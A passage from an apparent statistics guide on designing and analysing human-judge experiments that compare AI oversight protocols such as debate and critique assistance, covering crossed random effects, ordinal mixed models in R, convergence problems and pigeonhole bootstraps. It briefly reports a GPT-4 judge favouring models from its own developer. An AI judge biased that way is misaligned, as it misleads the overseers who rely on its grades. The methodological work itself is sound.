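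Leaving out the slopes therefore raises the false positive rate more as the number of grades grows. If debate had no average effect, the model without slopes would find a significant one about 9% of the time with 120 grades per protocol and about 19% with 480. The rate would keep rising towards 100%, because the model would estimate ever more precisely how debate affected these particular judges and items.

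*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that recruiting more people raises power more than collecting more trials from each person. When both judges and items are sampled, however, adding judges is not always better. Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging whichever sample has the greater variance, or the smaller sample if their variances are similar.

Variation between items also adds uncertainty to the estimated change in discrimination, because the change in slope compares debate's effect on good answers with its effect on bad ones. The variance of this estimate is approximately the sum of the residual and item parts divided by the variance of g, plus a judge part for how much the change in slope differs between judges. The variance of g is 2 when the reference grades are evenly spread, but about 1.3 in the earlier example, where 42 of the 60 answers deserve a 4 or a 5. A set of mostly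 good answers therefore makes the residual and item parts about 50% larger.

### Who grades what

If the researchers assigned eight judges to each protocol instead of having every judge use all three, the judge intercepts would no longer cancel, and a protocol could look better because it happened to get more lenient judges. The same would happen with items if each protocol had its own 20 answers. In the table below, each protocol still has 120 grades, and the intercept standard deviations are assumed to be 1 after adjusting for the reference grade.

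| Design | Judge part | Item part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and items meet every protocol | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| Each judge uses one protocol | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| Each item appears under one protocol | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.42 |
| Both restrictions | 0.266 | 0.109 | 0.66 |

If each judge used only one protocol and still graded 15 items, the study would need about 120 judges to be as precise as the original design is with 24. Using separate judges would, however, prevent them from carrying what they learned under one protocol into another. Using separate items has no comparable advantage, so the same answers should go through every protocol whenever possible.

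Judges could also grade the same answer under every protocol. This would cancel the judge-by-item variance when protocols are compared, and that variance can be large. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between raters accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, individual raters' reactions to particular faces for 33%, and error for the remaining 26%. With variances like these, a design that shows each face to a rater only once needs about 2.3 times as many ratings to make the residual part of the comparison's variance equally small.

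Judges of AI answers may disagree less than judges of faces, but a more serious problem is that a judge who has read a list of an answer's flaws can't then grade the answer as if the flaws were unknown. The invented experiment therefore never shows a judge the same item twice, as in the simulated experiments of Howcroft and Rieser, and accepts the larger residual.

How many items judges should share depends partly on cost. Judd and colleagues compare designs in which 30 people each give 15 responses. The study has only 15 targets if everyone responds to the same ones, and 450 if everyone has different ones. Using 450 targets makes the comparison more precise, provided that each target still appears under every condition. An intermediate design splits the people into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 targets, for 45 in total. In an oversight experiment, experts must provide a reference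 grade for every extra item, so an intermediate design is usually the practical choice.

### Order and carry-over

When each judge uses every protocol, grades are subject to order effects, such as practice and fatigue, and to carry-over, in which something learned under one protocol affects grades under the next. Randomising the order prevents practice or fatigue from systematically favouring one protocol. Adding each grade's position in the session to the model removes some of the remaining noise.

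Carry-over is harder to remove because it often runs in one direction. Suppose critique assistance raises the discrimination slope from 0.8 to 1.2, and judges who move on to consultancy keep half of this gain because they have learned what flaws to look for. If the order is random, half the judges use critique assistance before consultancy. The average consultancy slope is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the estimated benefit of critique assistance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Random effects don't correct this, because the model treats grades as independent once the judge and the item are accounted for.

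As a check, the analyst can compare the protocols using only the data from each judge's first protocol. This avoids carry-over but is much less precise, since it leaves only eight judges per protocol. If carry-over seems likely to be large, assigning each judge to one protocol from the start and recruiting more judges is better.

The order couldn't vary in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), in which 12 experts graded 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching quality. The experts first graded all the videos without help. They then saw an AI judge's grades and reasons, rated how much they agreed with them and could revise their own grades. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's grades with errors of at least two points, and 26 of these errors were suitable for analysis.

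Every expert graded every video both with and without help, so the design is fully crossed. A strict expert, a confusing video, or an expert's particular opinion of one video therefore can't explain the difference between the rounds. On the grades the researchers hadn't tampered with, the experts' average distance from the reference grade fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

But assistance always came second. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the scale or from having another chance to think, and no model can separate these from the effect of assistance when every assisted rating is also a second rating. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the improvement as an association. In the second round, they could have given each expert AI help with only six of the videos, arranged so that six of the experts had help with each video. Comparing assisted and unassisted ratings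 within that round would then have isolated the effect of assistance.

The planted errors provide some evidence that the experts weren't simply copying the AI. The experts gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct AI grade 77% of the time, counting ties as half. They revised 21% of their grades where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Only 17% of the revisions in response to planted errors moved towards the AI's grade and away from the reference grade. But these results also make it more plausible that a second look caused some of the improvement.

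The estimated improvement also depends on the reference grades. A researcher set the main reference grades after reading the AI's comments, which could favour experts who had read the same comments. With references based only on the experts' unaided grades, the improvement fell from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. Those references may have the opposite bias, because each expert's first grade helped to set them.

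Dong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.19 for the main improvement. They resampled the videos but not the experts, so the interval describes what might happen if the same 12 experts graded other videos. Eight of them improved and none got clearly worse, which suggests that other experts might improve too, but the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling experts. The videos cover only four topics, with three videos on each, so they are less varied than 12 independent items would be.

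### AI models as judges

An AI judge can grade the same answer hundreds of times at little cost. If the grades vary from run to run, averaging them gives a better estimate of that model's typical grade. But the runs share the same training and biases, so they are repeated measurements from one judge rather than a sample of judges.

*EduPanel* illustrates the difference. Its Gemini-based judge graded each video in three separate runs, and the grades for the same video and aspect had an average standard deviation of only about 0.13. Yet on aspects that depended on the pictures, its grades were 0.67 too high on average, while those of a GPT model run through the same process were only 0.06 too high. Someone who treated the three Gemini runs as three judges would have concluded that the judges agreed closely and seen no sign that another model might grade quite differently.

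*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* makes the same point about rankings of language models. If a judge is biased, collecting more comparisons narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the paper's data, a GPT-4 judge's bias towards models from its own developer multiplied their odds of winning a comparison by about 1.5. An oversight experiment in which the judge and one debater come from the same developer could have a similar bias, and more runs would not expose it.

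With a single AI judge, J in the variance formula is 1. Suppose the judge grades the 60 items so many times that the residual part is nearly zero, and that the debate effect varies as before. The item part alone gives a standard error of 0.08, so a debate effect of 0.5 would be highly significant. But with a standard deviation of 0.5 between judges, the effect for another judge model could easily be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5.

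The data can't show how large this variation is, because a single model provides no information about differences between models. The analyst has to leave the judge terms out:

`grade ~ x * g + (1 + x | item)`

The conclusion then applies to new items graded by the same model. A second model would give only one difference between models, far too little to estimate the judge-slope variance. With two or three models, it is better to treat the model as a fixed effect, let the protocol effect differ between models and report each model's result separately. Such a study still generalises only over items, although similar results from very different models would make the finding more credible.

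A dozen models may not amount to a dozen independent judges. Several may come from the same developer or have been trained on similar data, so they may make the same mistakes. Giving one model different prompts or personas shows whether the result depends on the wording, but it doesn't add independent judges because every prompt goes to the same model.

The arguments in a debate are another source of variation. If an AI judge grades one debate transcript 100 times, the result may depend on a point that the critic happened to make in that transcript. Generating a new debate for each run averages over these differences in argument, so it is usually a better use of the same budget. But the debaters remain fixed, so an experiment with a single critic model can't show how well debate would work with another.

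## Fitting the model and testing the protocol effect

Statistical software will return estimates even for models that are too complex for the data. This is a risk with 360 grades from 24 judges, so the analyst has to keep the model small and recognise the signs of a bad fit.

### Preparing the data and the formula

In R, the analyst first declares that the grades are ordered:

`grades$grade <- factor(grades$grade, levels = 1:5, ordered = TRUE)`

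Listing the levels matters most when the grades are words, because R would otherwise sort them alphabetically and put "excellent" below "poor".

Three protocols need two contrasts, which are columns of numbers that represent the comparisons of interest:

| Protocol | `debate` | `critique` |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Debate | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Critique assistance | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The `debate` coefficient is then the difference between debate and consultancy, and the `critique` coefficient is the difference between critique assistance and consultancy. Both columns average zero, so the coefficient for the reference grade g describes the average protocol. With columns of 0s and 1s, it would describe consultancy alone.

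If every effect that can vary between judges or items did so, each judge would have six random terms and each item three. The model would need 27 variances and correlations to describe them, far too many for this experiment. A smaller model gives each combination of judge and protocol, and of item and protocol, its own deviation:

`f <- grade ~ (debate + critique) * g + (1 | judge) + (1 | judge:protocol) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:protocol)`

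This requires estimating four variances and no correlations, but it assumes that, for every pair of protocols, the difference between the two varies by the same amount across judges, and likewise across items. R Documentation's *Cumulative Link Mixed Models* uses the same kind of term in an example where people rate soups.

That formula suits a test of leniency. To test discrimination, the analyst replaces `(1 | judge:protocol)` with `(0 + g | judge:protocol)`, which lets each judge's response to quality differ between protocols. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 sampled units to find which random slopes this test needs. When two interacting variables both varied within each unit, as protocol and reference grade do for each judge, a model with only the slope for their interaction had a false positive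 rate of 5% to 6%. Including every slope except that one gave a rate of 10% to 24%, slightly worse than including no slopes.

Items are different because each has only one reference grade, so the slope that matters is the one for protocol, even though the test concerns the interaction. Leaving out that slope gave false positive rates of 17% to 40% in Barr's simulations, which had 4 to 16 observations of each unit per condition. The invented experiment has only two grades per item under each protocol, so leaving it out would inflate the false positive rate less.

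Either of two R packages can fit the model:

`clmm(f, data = grades)`

`brm(f, family = cumulative("logit"), data = grades)`

The first command uses the ordinal package, which fits by maximum likelihood and is faster than brms, the Bayesian package used in the second. Fitting both crossed random effects and a different spread for each protocol requires brms, because `clmm` has no scale term. The brms formula then becomes `bf(f) + lf(disc ~ 0 + protocol, cmc = FALSE)`, where a positive `disc` coefficient means a narrower spread.

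### How the packages estimate the model

Both packages use the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed grades for given parameter values. If we knew every random effect, we could calculate it by multiplying 360 grade probabilities. Since we don't, we have to average over all the values the random effects could take. When judges are the only random term, we can average one judge at a time. When judges share items, the average covers all 336 random effects in the formula at once and has no exact solution.

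The Laplace approximation finds the most plausible set of random effects and treats the likelihood around it as a bell-shaped curve. Quadrature evaluates the likelihood at several points instead, which is usually more accurate, but `clmm` supports it only for models with a single random term. In the R Project's test output for the wine ratings from nine judges, the standard deviation between judges was 1.131 with the Laplace approximation and 1.135 with ten-point quadrature, and the temperature effect was 3.06 with both. Requesting quadrature with an added random term for bottles made `clmm` stop with an error.

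The wine judges gave eight ratings each. The Laplace approximation tends to be less accurate when each random effect depends on only a few observations, such as the two grades for each item under each protocol. Fitting the same model in brms is a useful check on the approximation.

Bayesian estimation combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values were plausible before the experiment. The software then draws thousands of sets of parameter values, with more plausible sets appearing more often. The draws vary in how much judges differ, so the interval for the protocol effect accounts for that uncertainty. Maximum likelihood instead gives a single estimate of each variance.

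*Ordinal Models* analyzes 1,160 mood ratings from people at six festivals. Those who had recently taken hallucinogens were in a better mood by 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.56. When the model let this difference vary between festivals, the estimate was 0.33 and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The estimated standard deviation of the difference across festivals was also 0.33, with plausible values from 0.01 to 1.06. If that standard deviation had been known to be 0.33 and the festivals had been equally large, the interval for the mood difference would have been about 0.64 wide instead of 0.93. Much of the widening therefore came from uncertainty about how much the difference varied between festivals.

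With only a handful of judges, the prior on the standard deviation can affect the result, so the analyst should refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Testing the coefficient

The p-values in the `clmm` summary come from Wald tests, which divide each coefficient by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. A likelihood-ratio test instead fits the model with and without the coefficient and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. For a single coefficient, the effect is significant at the 0.05 level if that doubled difference is above 3.84.

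To test whether debate changes discrimination, the analyst removes the product of `debate` and `g` from the second model and compares the two with `anova(smaller, full)`. Barr and colleagues warn against removing the matching random slope at the same time, because the comparison would then test more than the average effect. For models without random effects, `anova` output is also easy to misread, because the function runs Wald tests on a single model but a likelihood-ratio test on two, as Christensen documents in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*.

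Wald tests can give p-values that are too small when there are few judges, because they don't account for uncertainty in the estimated variation between judges. Suppose we could measure each judge's response to debate perfectly, so that the only uncertainty came from the choice of judges. With four judges, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance would be a quarter too low on average and would vary widely from study to study. A Wald test would give a false positive about 19% of the time, and a likelihood-ratio test about 12%. With 24 judges, the rates would be about 7% and 6%.

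Barr and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a continuous outcome and 24 participants. With all random slopes included, the false positive rate for Wald-type tests was 7.2% with 12 items and 6.3% with 24. For likelihood-ratio tests, it was 5.9% with 12 items and 5.6% with 24. The likelihood-ratio test is therefore the better default, but four judges are still too few when using it.

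A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that debate has a positive effect, or that the effect is large enough to matter. In the previous section's example, an estimated effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.27 had a p-value of about 0.06. With a nearly flat prior, the probability that this effect is positive is about 97%. Both figures come from the same evidence, though the 97% may sound more convincing. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 would shrink the estimate to about 0.39 and lower the probability to about 95%.

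A high p-value or a wide interval does not show that a protocol has no effect. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, planned to use Bayes factors because some of its hypotheses predicted no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect. Its value depends heavily on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts, which researchers should decide in advance.

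### Checking predicted grades against observed ones

A significant coefficient is not evidence that the model fits. In brms, this command plots the observed number of each grade under each protocol beside the numbers in datasets simulated from the fitted model:

`pp_check(fit, type = "bars_grouped", group = "protocol")`

If debate produced far fewer 5s than the simulations did, for example, a single debate coefficient probably misses an effect at the top of the scale. The analyst can make the same plot for each reference grade to check whether the slope is constant.

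With `clmm`, the analyst has to simulate the grades separately, drawing new judges and items from the estimated distributions. Setting all the random effects to zero gives the probabilities for a typical judge and item, which differ from the percentages expected across the whole experiment. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2, and the judge and item random intercepts each have a standard deviation of 1. A typical judge would give a typical item a 5 about 12% of the time under consultancy, but about 18% of all consultancy grades would be 5s. An analyst who compared the data with the 12% figure would wrongly conclude that the model fits poorly.

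### Singular fits

A fit is singular when an estimated variance is zero or an estimated correlation is exactly 1 or −1. This usually means the data contain too little information to separate real variation from noise.

The invented experiment would often produce singular fits. Suppose the protocol effect has the standard deviations assumed earlier, 0.5 between judges and 0.6 between items. Each judge's average impression under a protocol depends on five grades, so its noise has a variance of about 0.66, roughly five times the true judge-by-protocol variance of 0.125. In nearly a quarter of experiments, the averages would vary less than expected from noise alone, and the estimated variance would be zero. The probability is similar for items, so about four in ten experiments would have at least one variance estimated as zero.

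A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that all judges respond to debate in the same way. It also leaves variation in how judges respond out of the standard error, which makes the test reject the null hypothesis too often.

In `clmm`, the problem may appear as a warning about the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. The function searches over the logarithm of each standard deviation. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the search can keep moving toward ever lower values while the likelihood barely changes. Standard errors may then be missing or huge. Christensen explains that when the Hessian is singular, the search has converged but the data do not determine every parameter uniquely.

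If the estimated variance of a random intercept is zero, dropping that term usually does little harm. If the zero estimate is for the variation that matters for the test, it is better to refit the model in brms with a prior that allows moderate differences between judges and see how much the interval widens.

### Failed convergence

A fit fails to converge when the search stops before reaching the peak of the likelihood, and estimates from such a fit shouldn't appear as results. The `clmm` output includes the largest gradient, which measures the steepness at the stopping point and should be close to zero, and a condition number. A very large condition number means that some combination of parameters is barely determined. For the wine model with one random term, the largest gradient was 0.00001 and the condition number was 28.

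When a model doesn't converge, Barr and colleagues recommend first checking the data and the formula for mistakes, then centring the predictors and allowing more iterations. Convergence can also fail because a few judges have hardly any grades under one protocol, in which case replacing those judges may be better than simplifying the model for everyone. If the model still doesn't converge, the correlations between random effects should be removed first, then the random intercepts if necessary, but the random slope for the effect under test should stay.

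They also warn that convergence problems are more common with categorical outcomes, because a category carries less information than a measurement and probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to estimate. In their hardest simulated case with continuous data, 99.6% of the full models converged, but the rate is probably lower for grades.

### Empty grade categories

If nobody gives a particular grade, the data contain no information about the threshold that separates it from its neighbour. The analyst can fit the model to the grades that appear, but the fitted model will give the missing grade a probability of zero.

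A grade missing under only one protocol is a less serious problem, because all protocols share the same thresholds. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* analyses 102 ratings of how useful people found four kinds of training. Only one person gave the lowest rating, so it was missing for the other three kinds. The model still estimated the lowest threshold, at −2.59, but with a standard error of 0.44, compared with 0.24 for the highest.

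Empty categories cause much more trouble in models with category-specific effects. If nobody gives a 1 under debate, the estimated effect at the lowest boundary can grow without limit. The standard error grows too, so a Wald test can miss even a strong effect. In the festival data, none of the 184 people who had recently taken hallucinogens chose either of the two lowest mood ratings. *Ordinal Models* used a prior to estimate the effect at the lowest boundary, but the interval ran from −2.00 to 3.02, almost as wide as the prior. At the highest boundary, the interval ran from 0.06 to 0.49.

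Before fitting a model, researchers can tabulate grades by protocol to find grades that are rare or missing under some protocols. The usual remedies are to estimate a single protocol effect across the whole scale or to merge the rare grade with its neighbour. Researchers should set the rule for merging before they see which protocol it favours.

### How many random slopes to keep

Against the advice of Barr and colleagues to keep every random slope that the design allows, Matuschek and colleagues would keep only the random effects that the data support. The two groups' simulations, both with continuous outcomes, show what each side fears:

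| Simulation | Variation in the effect | Model | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues: 24 people, 24 items | Often large | All slopes | 5.6% | 61% |
| | | Intercepts only | 49.8% | 94% |
| Matuschek and colleagues: 50 people, 20 items | None | All slopes | 3.0% | 36% |
| | | Intercepts only | 5.1% | 46% |

The 94% power in the second row is inflated by a high false positive rate. After Barr and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to bring that rate down to 5%, the intercepts-only model had 53% power, compared with 59% for the full model. In the last two rows, however, the full model finds a fifth fewer true effects because it allows for variation that doesn't exist.

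Matuschek and colleagues also simulated slopes of different sizes and used each dataset to select one of five models. They started with the full model and removed terms until the fit became significantly worse, using a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05 so that slopes were harder to discard. The selected models had more power than the full model when the slopes were small, and their false positive rate was never much above the full model's highest rate. With only 30 people and 10 items, the advantage extended to larger slopes. Barr and colleagues also found that careful selection could control false positives, but they thought the gain in power was too small to justify the extra uncertainty.

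The results differ largely because the simulations assumed different amounts of variation in the slopes. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, slopes typically varied about as much as the residual error. In those of Matuschek and colleagues, the standard deviation of the slopes was at most 0.4 times that of the residual. The invented experiment is closer to Matuschek and colleagues' simulations, since its assumed slope standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6 are about 0.3 times that of the residual. Nobody knows the true ratio for most oversight protocols. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, still describes the choice between the two approaches as a major source of disagreement.

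The two sides agree that random intercepts alone can be dangerous, and Barr and colleagues accept that selection may be easier to justify with categorical data. Selection protects the test only if the right slope is among the candidates. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used `clmm` to test whether language models give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas in groups than alone. Letting the effect of repetition vary between dilemmas improved the fit greatly (p < 0.001), but none of the three candidate models let the tested effect, that of being in a group, vary between dilemmas.

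For a confirmatory comparison of protocols, it is still safer to let the protocol effect vary by judge and item, and to simplify other parts of the model instead. In the invented experiment, this raises the standard error from 0.23 to 0.27, a modest loss of precision for a conclusion meant to apply to other judges and answers.

### When a preregistered model doesn't fit

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 participants four two-option questions each, drawn from a pool of 192. Before and after talking with a language model, participants gave the probability that each answer was correct. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The preregistered mixed models had random effects for participants and questions, and fixed effects for numeracy, performance on a reasoning test, question topic and whether participants knew about a bonus.

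Some of these models were singular or failed to converge, and the model of accuracy, a right-or-wrong outcome, failed altogether. With four answers per participant and about four per question, there was little information for estimating so many terms. Recchia and colleagues therefore also reported simplified models without the participant and question terms or the extra fixed effects. These always produced estimates, but they treated answers from the same participant or to the same question as independent.

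Participants who had read both arguments moved an average of 1.07 towards the model's original guess on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for those who hadn't. The p-value for this difference was 0.01 in the full linear model, 0.02 in the simplified linear model and below 0.001 in an exploratory t-test. The outcome was continuous, so the linear models had no thresholds, but the same problems arise with grades.

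All three results are significant, but they probably don't measure the same effect. Participants moved 0.71 further towards the model's guess when it was right than when it was wrong, but the simplified statistical model's coefficient for this difference was 0.59. If the predictors were coded as 0s and 1s, that coefficient would describe only one of the two groups, which would explain the discrepancy, since adding half of the 0.25 interaction to 0.59 gives about 0.71. With this coding, the coefficient for reading both arguments would also describe only some of the questions, probably the quarter on which the model's guess was wrong, whereas the t-test covers all of them.

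For their second study, Recchia and colleagues preregistered rules for falling back to simpler models. Each of the 106 participants researched 48 questions online after reading a model's answer. Half also received research guidelines written by the model. The log-odds participants gave to the correct answer rose by 1.00 on average with the guidelines and by 1.17 without them. The preregistered t-test on participants' averages gave p = 0.09, while a secondary mixed model gave p = 0.010 and suggested that the guidelines did harm.

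The t-test is more credible here. The mixed model converged, followed the preregistration and had random intercepts for participants, topics and questions, but it didn't let improvement over time vary between participants. Barr's simulations show that this random slope is essential when groups of different people are compared over time. The mixed model's standard error was 0.060, whereas the scatter of participants' improvements implies about 0.094. A test that used the smaller figure would have a false positive rate of about 21%.

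A fallback plan should specify which terms to remove and in what order. The plan in *ManyBabies 3* removed slopes for interactions first, then slopes for laboratories, then slopes for participants, and intercepts last. Barr and colleagues' results suggest removing the intercepts before the slope for the main comparison. For the invented experiment, the plan could be to try a longer search, then drop random intercepts that aren't needed for the test, and finally fit the original formula in brms with priors chosen in advance. It would never drop the judge-by-protocol or item-by-protocol term needed for the test.

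## Comparing protocols by bootstrap

A mixed model gives a trustworthy standard error only if its assumptions about judges and items are roughly right, and sometimes it doesn't converge. The bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling the data. The analyst randomly draws about as many observations as the original data contains, with replacement, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a percentile interval.

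The bootstrap works for almost any statistic, including ones with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the ratio of slope to spread. But the resamples have to differ from the original data roughly as a repeat of the experiment would, so the analyst has to decide what a repeat would change.

### Grades, items, judges or both

An analyst can resample single grades, whole items with all their grades, whole judges with all theirs, or judges and items together. The last option is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Owen (2007) analysed in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*. The invented experiment forms a table with 24 rows for judges and 60 columns for items, in which 360 of the 1,440 cells contain a grade. The analyst draws 24 rows and, separately, 60 columns, both with replacement, and keeps the grades where they meet. If judge J01 is drawn twice and item A07 three times, the grade that J01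 gave A07 appears six times. The analyst does not fill in empty cells.

Suppose the grades have a variance of 0.3 between judges and 0.5 between items, with a residual variance of 0.7. These are variances of the grades themselves, not of latent impressions. For the mean of all 360 grades, the four options give roughly these standard errors:

| Unit resampled | What the interval describes | Standard error |
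|---|---|---|
| Single grades | 360 new judges, each grading a different new item | 0.06 |
| Items | The same judges grading new items | 0.11 |
| Judges | New judges grading the same items | 0.13 |
| Judges and items | New judges grading new items | 0.18 |

The true standard error for new judges and new items is 0.15. The naive bootstrap, which resamples individual grades, gives less than half of that because it treats the experiment as much larger than it was. Resampling only items or only judges gives a reasonable standard error for new items with the same judges or new judges with the same items, respectively.

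Owen's formulas explain the first and last rows. Let N be the number of grades, nⱼ the number from the same judge (15) and nᵢ the number for the same item (6). Let sⱼ², sᵢ² and sₑ² be the judge, item and residual variances. The true variance of the mean is:

(nⱼsⱼ² + nᵢsᵢ² + sₑ²)/N

This is (4.5 + 3 + 0.7)/360, or 0.0228, and its square root is 0.15. The naive bootstrap gives about:

(sⱼ² + sᵢ² + sₑ²)/N

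The multipliers 15 and 6 have disappeared, leaving 1.5/360 and a standard error of 0.06. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives about:

((nⱼ + 2)sⱼ² + (nᵢ + 2)sᵢ² + 3sₑ²)/N

The variance is (5.1 + 4 + 2.1)/360, so the standard error is 0.18. Owen's exact formula, which allows for the small numbers of judges and items, gives 0.17.

If some judges grade more than others, nⱼ is an average over grades rather than judges, so judges who grade more get more weight. Suppose half the judges gave 25 grades each and half gave 5. Judges would still average 15 grades each, but nⱼ would be about 21.7, and the judge part of the variance would rise by nearly half.

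The residual variance is multiplied by 3 because the bootstrap resamples both judges and items. The number of times each judge or item appears in a resample has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. A grade's number of copies is the product of its judge's count and its item's count, which has a variance of about 3. The overstatement is slight when judges and items each have many grades and the residual doesn't dominate, and it is never much more than threefold. The naive bootstrap can be far less accurate. In the Netflix film ratings that Owen analysed, the multiplier for films is about 56,200, and the naive bootstrap replaces it with 1.

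### Why no bootstrap is exact

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no ordinary resampling scheme can estimate this variance correctly in general. In a full table, every judge grades every item. If the random draws don't depend on the grades, the variance of the resampled mean is a quadratic function of the grades that can never be negative. But only one unbiased estimate is quadratic and treats all judges alike and all items alike. It adds the variation between judges' averages to the variation between items' averages, then subtracts the residual variation because both averages contain it. This estimate is occasionally negative, so it can't be the variance of any bootstrap. McCullagh also showed that more data doesn't remove the problem, because every consistent estimate of this kind can also be negative.

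The proof still allows for a valid standard error, and McCullagh gives a formula that replaces negative components with zero and works well in large tables. The proof also leaves open schemes in which the draws depend on the grades, although McCullagh doubted that the example he sketched would succeed.

### The difference between two protocols

Comparing protocols requires the standard error of a difference, and the methods rank in a different order for that standard error. If the effect of debate on the grade has a standard deviation of 0.3 between judges and 0.4 between items, the variance of the difference between debate and consultancy is 2 × 0.7/120 + 0.09/24 + 0.16/60, or 0.018, and the standard error is 0.13. The judges' general leniency and the items' general quality cancel, as they do in the mixed model.

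| Method | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.13 |
| Single grades, within each protocol | 0.16 |
| Items only | 0.14 |
| Judges only | 0.15 |
| Judges and items, drawn separately for each protocol | 0.32 |
| Judges and items, same draw for both protocols | 0.26 |

Resampling single grades now makes the interval too wide, because it counts judge leniency and item quality as noise. Drawing a separate set of judges and items for each protocol is much worse, because one protocol may then get the lenient judges by luck, which couldn't happen in the real experiment.

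The paired pigeonhole bootstrap uses the same draw for both protocols. This is better than using separate draws, but the standard error is still about twice the true one. After leniency and item quality cancel, most of the remaining variance is residual variance, which the pigeonhole bootstrap triples. The resamples also unbalance the design. If a resample omits judge J01, item A07 loses a consultancy grade but keeps its debate grades, so the quality of A07 no longer cancels.

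The analyst can reduce the second problem by adjusting for judge and item averages in every resample, which would lower the standard error to about 0.20 at best. Owen mentions a correction that addresses both problems. The pigeonhole variance is too large by about twice the naive variance, so the analyst can run both bootstraps and subtract twice the naive variance from the pigeonhole variance. Here that gives 0.067 − 2 × 0.026, or about 0.016, and a standard error of 0.13. In an experiment this small, the corrected variance is noisy and can be negative, as one would expect from McCullagh's proof.

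Because of this excess width, some researchers resample only judges or only items. Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, include every appropriate random effect in the fitted model but resample only the one with the most levels. In the invented experiment, this means resampling the 60 items, which gives 0.14, very close to the true value. The agreement is partly luck, because the noise from unbalanced resamples happens to offset the missing variation between judges.

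The same rule can fail badly. Suppose 240 crowd workers each grade the same 12 answers, four under each protocol, with the variances unchanged. An analyst following the rule would resample workers and get a standard error of about 0.05. The true standard error is 0.12, nearly all of it from the choice of answers. If debate had no average effect, a test using 0.05 would still find an effect about 39% of the time.

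Bakshy and Eckles (2013) simulated this problem in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, with users who saw advertisements in one of two conditions. The treatment had no average effect but helped some advertisements and hurt others. When advertisements varied moderately in appeal, and their appeal in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.75, 95% intervals from resampling users alone contained the true difference only 87.5% of the time. Resampling both users and advertisements gave intervals that were slightly too wide. The average observation in these simulations shared its advertisement with thousands of other observations, so the tripled residual mattered much less than it does with two grades per item under each protocol.

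They also tested the methods on real Facebook data by splitting users into random groups that all received the same treatment. Resampling users alone passed this check, but the check can't expose the problem because a treatment identical to the control has no effect that could vary between items. An oversight researcher who validated a bootstrap by comparing consultancy with itself would miss the problem for the same reason.

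### Running a paired pigeonhole bootstrap

1. Draw 24 judges with replacement from the 24 in the experiment and, separately, 60 items from the 60.
2. Give each grade a weight equal to the number of times its judge came up multiplied by the number of times its item came up. Use the same draws for every protocol.
3. Recalculate the whole statistic from the weighted grades. This could be the difference in mean grades, the difference in the share of 5s, or a coefficient from a refitted ordinal model.
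4. Repeat the first three steps at least 2,000 times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and check that their average is close to the original estimate.
6. Repeat the procedure with single grades as the unit, to see how much the correction would change the answer.

A resample contains about 64% of the judges and 64% of the items on average, and therefore only about 146 of the 360 original grades. Rare grades may vanish from some resamples, and with them a threshold of the ordinal model. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, describe a version that avoids this. Each judge and each item gets an independent random weight with a mean and variance of 1, and each grade gets the product of the two. If the weights come from an exponential distribution, none of them is zero, so every grade stays in the data. In R, one repetition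 takes two lines, provided that the judge and item columns are factors:

`w <- rexp(24)[grades$judge] * rexp(60)[grades$item]`

`clm(grade ~ (debate + critique) * g, data = grades, weights = w)`

The `clm` function fits a cumulative-link model without random effects, which can be left out because the resampling accounts for the dependence between grades. Without random intercepts, the model's coefficients are somewhat smaller than those of the mixed model.

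Refitting the mixed model on each bootstrap sample is possible but slower and easier to get wrong. If a judge is drawn twice, each copy needs its own label, or the model will treat them as one judge with twice the data. The copied grades also look like perfect agreement, which can inflate the estimated variances and shift the coefficients. Comparing the average bootstrap estimate with the original estimate helps reveal such a shift.

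Owen found such a shift in the Netflix data, which contain about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films. Sunday ratings were 0.0206 points higher than Tuesday ratings on average. In ten pigeonhole resamples, the average ratings for each day were not centred on their original values, but they were off by nearly the same amount for both days, so the mean difference between the days was 0.0214. This is about eight times the standard deviation of the resampled differences, which is strong evidence that the tiny difference was not due to chance in which customers and films were in the data.

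Owen and Eckles extend the method to any number of crossed samples. A study with several critic models could resample them along with the judges and items, but this would raise the multiplier on the residual variance from 3 to 7.

### Few judges and related judges

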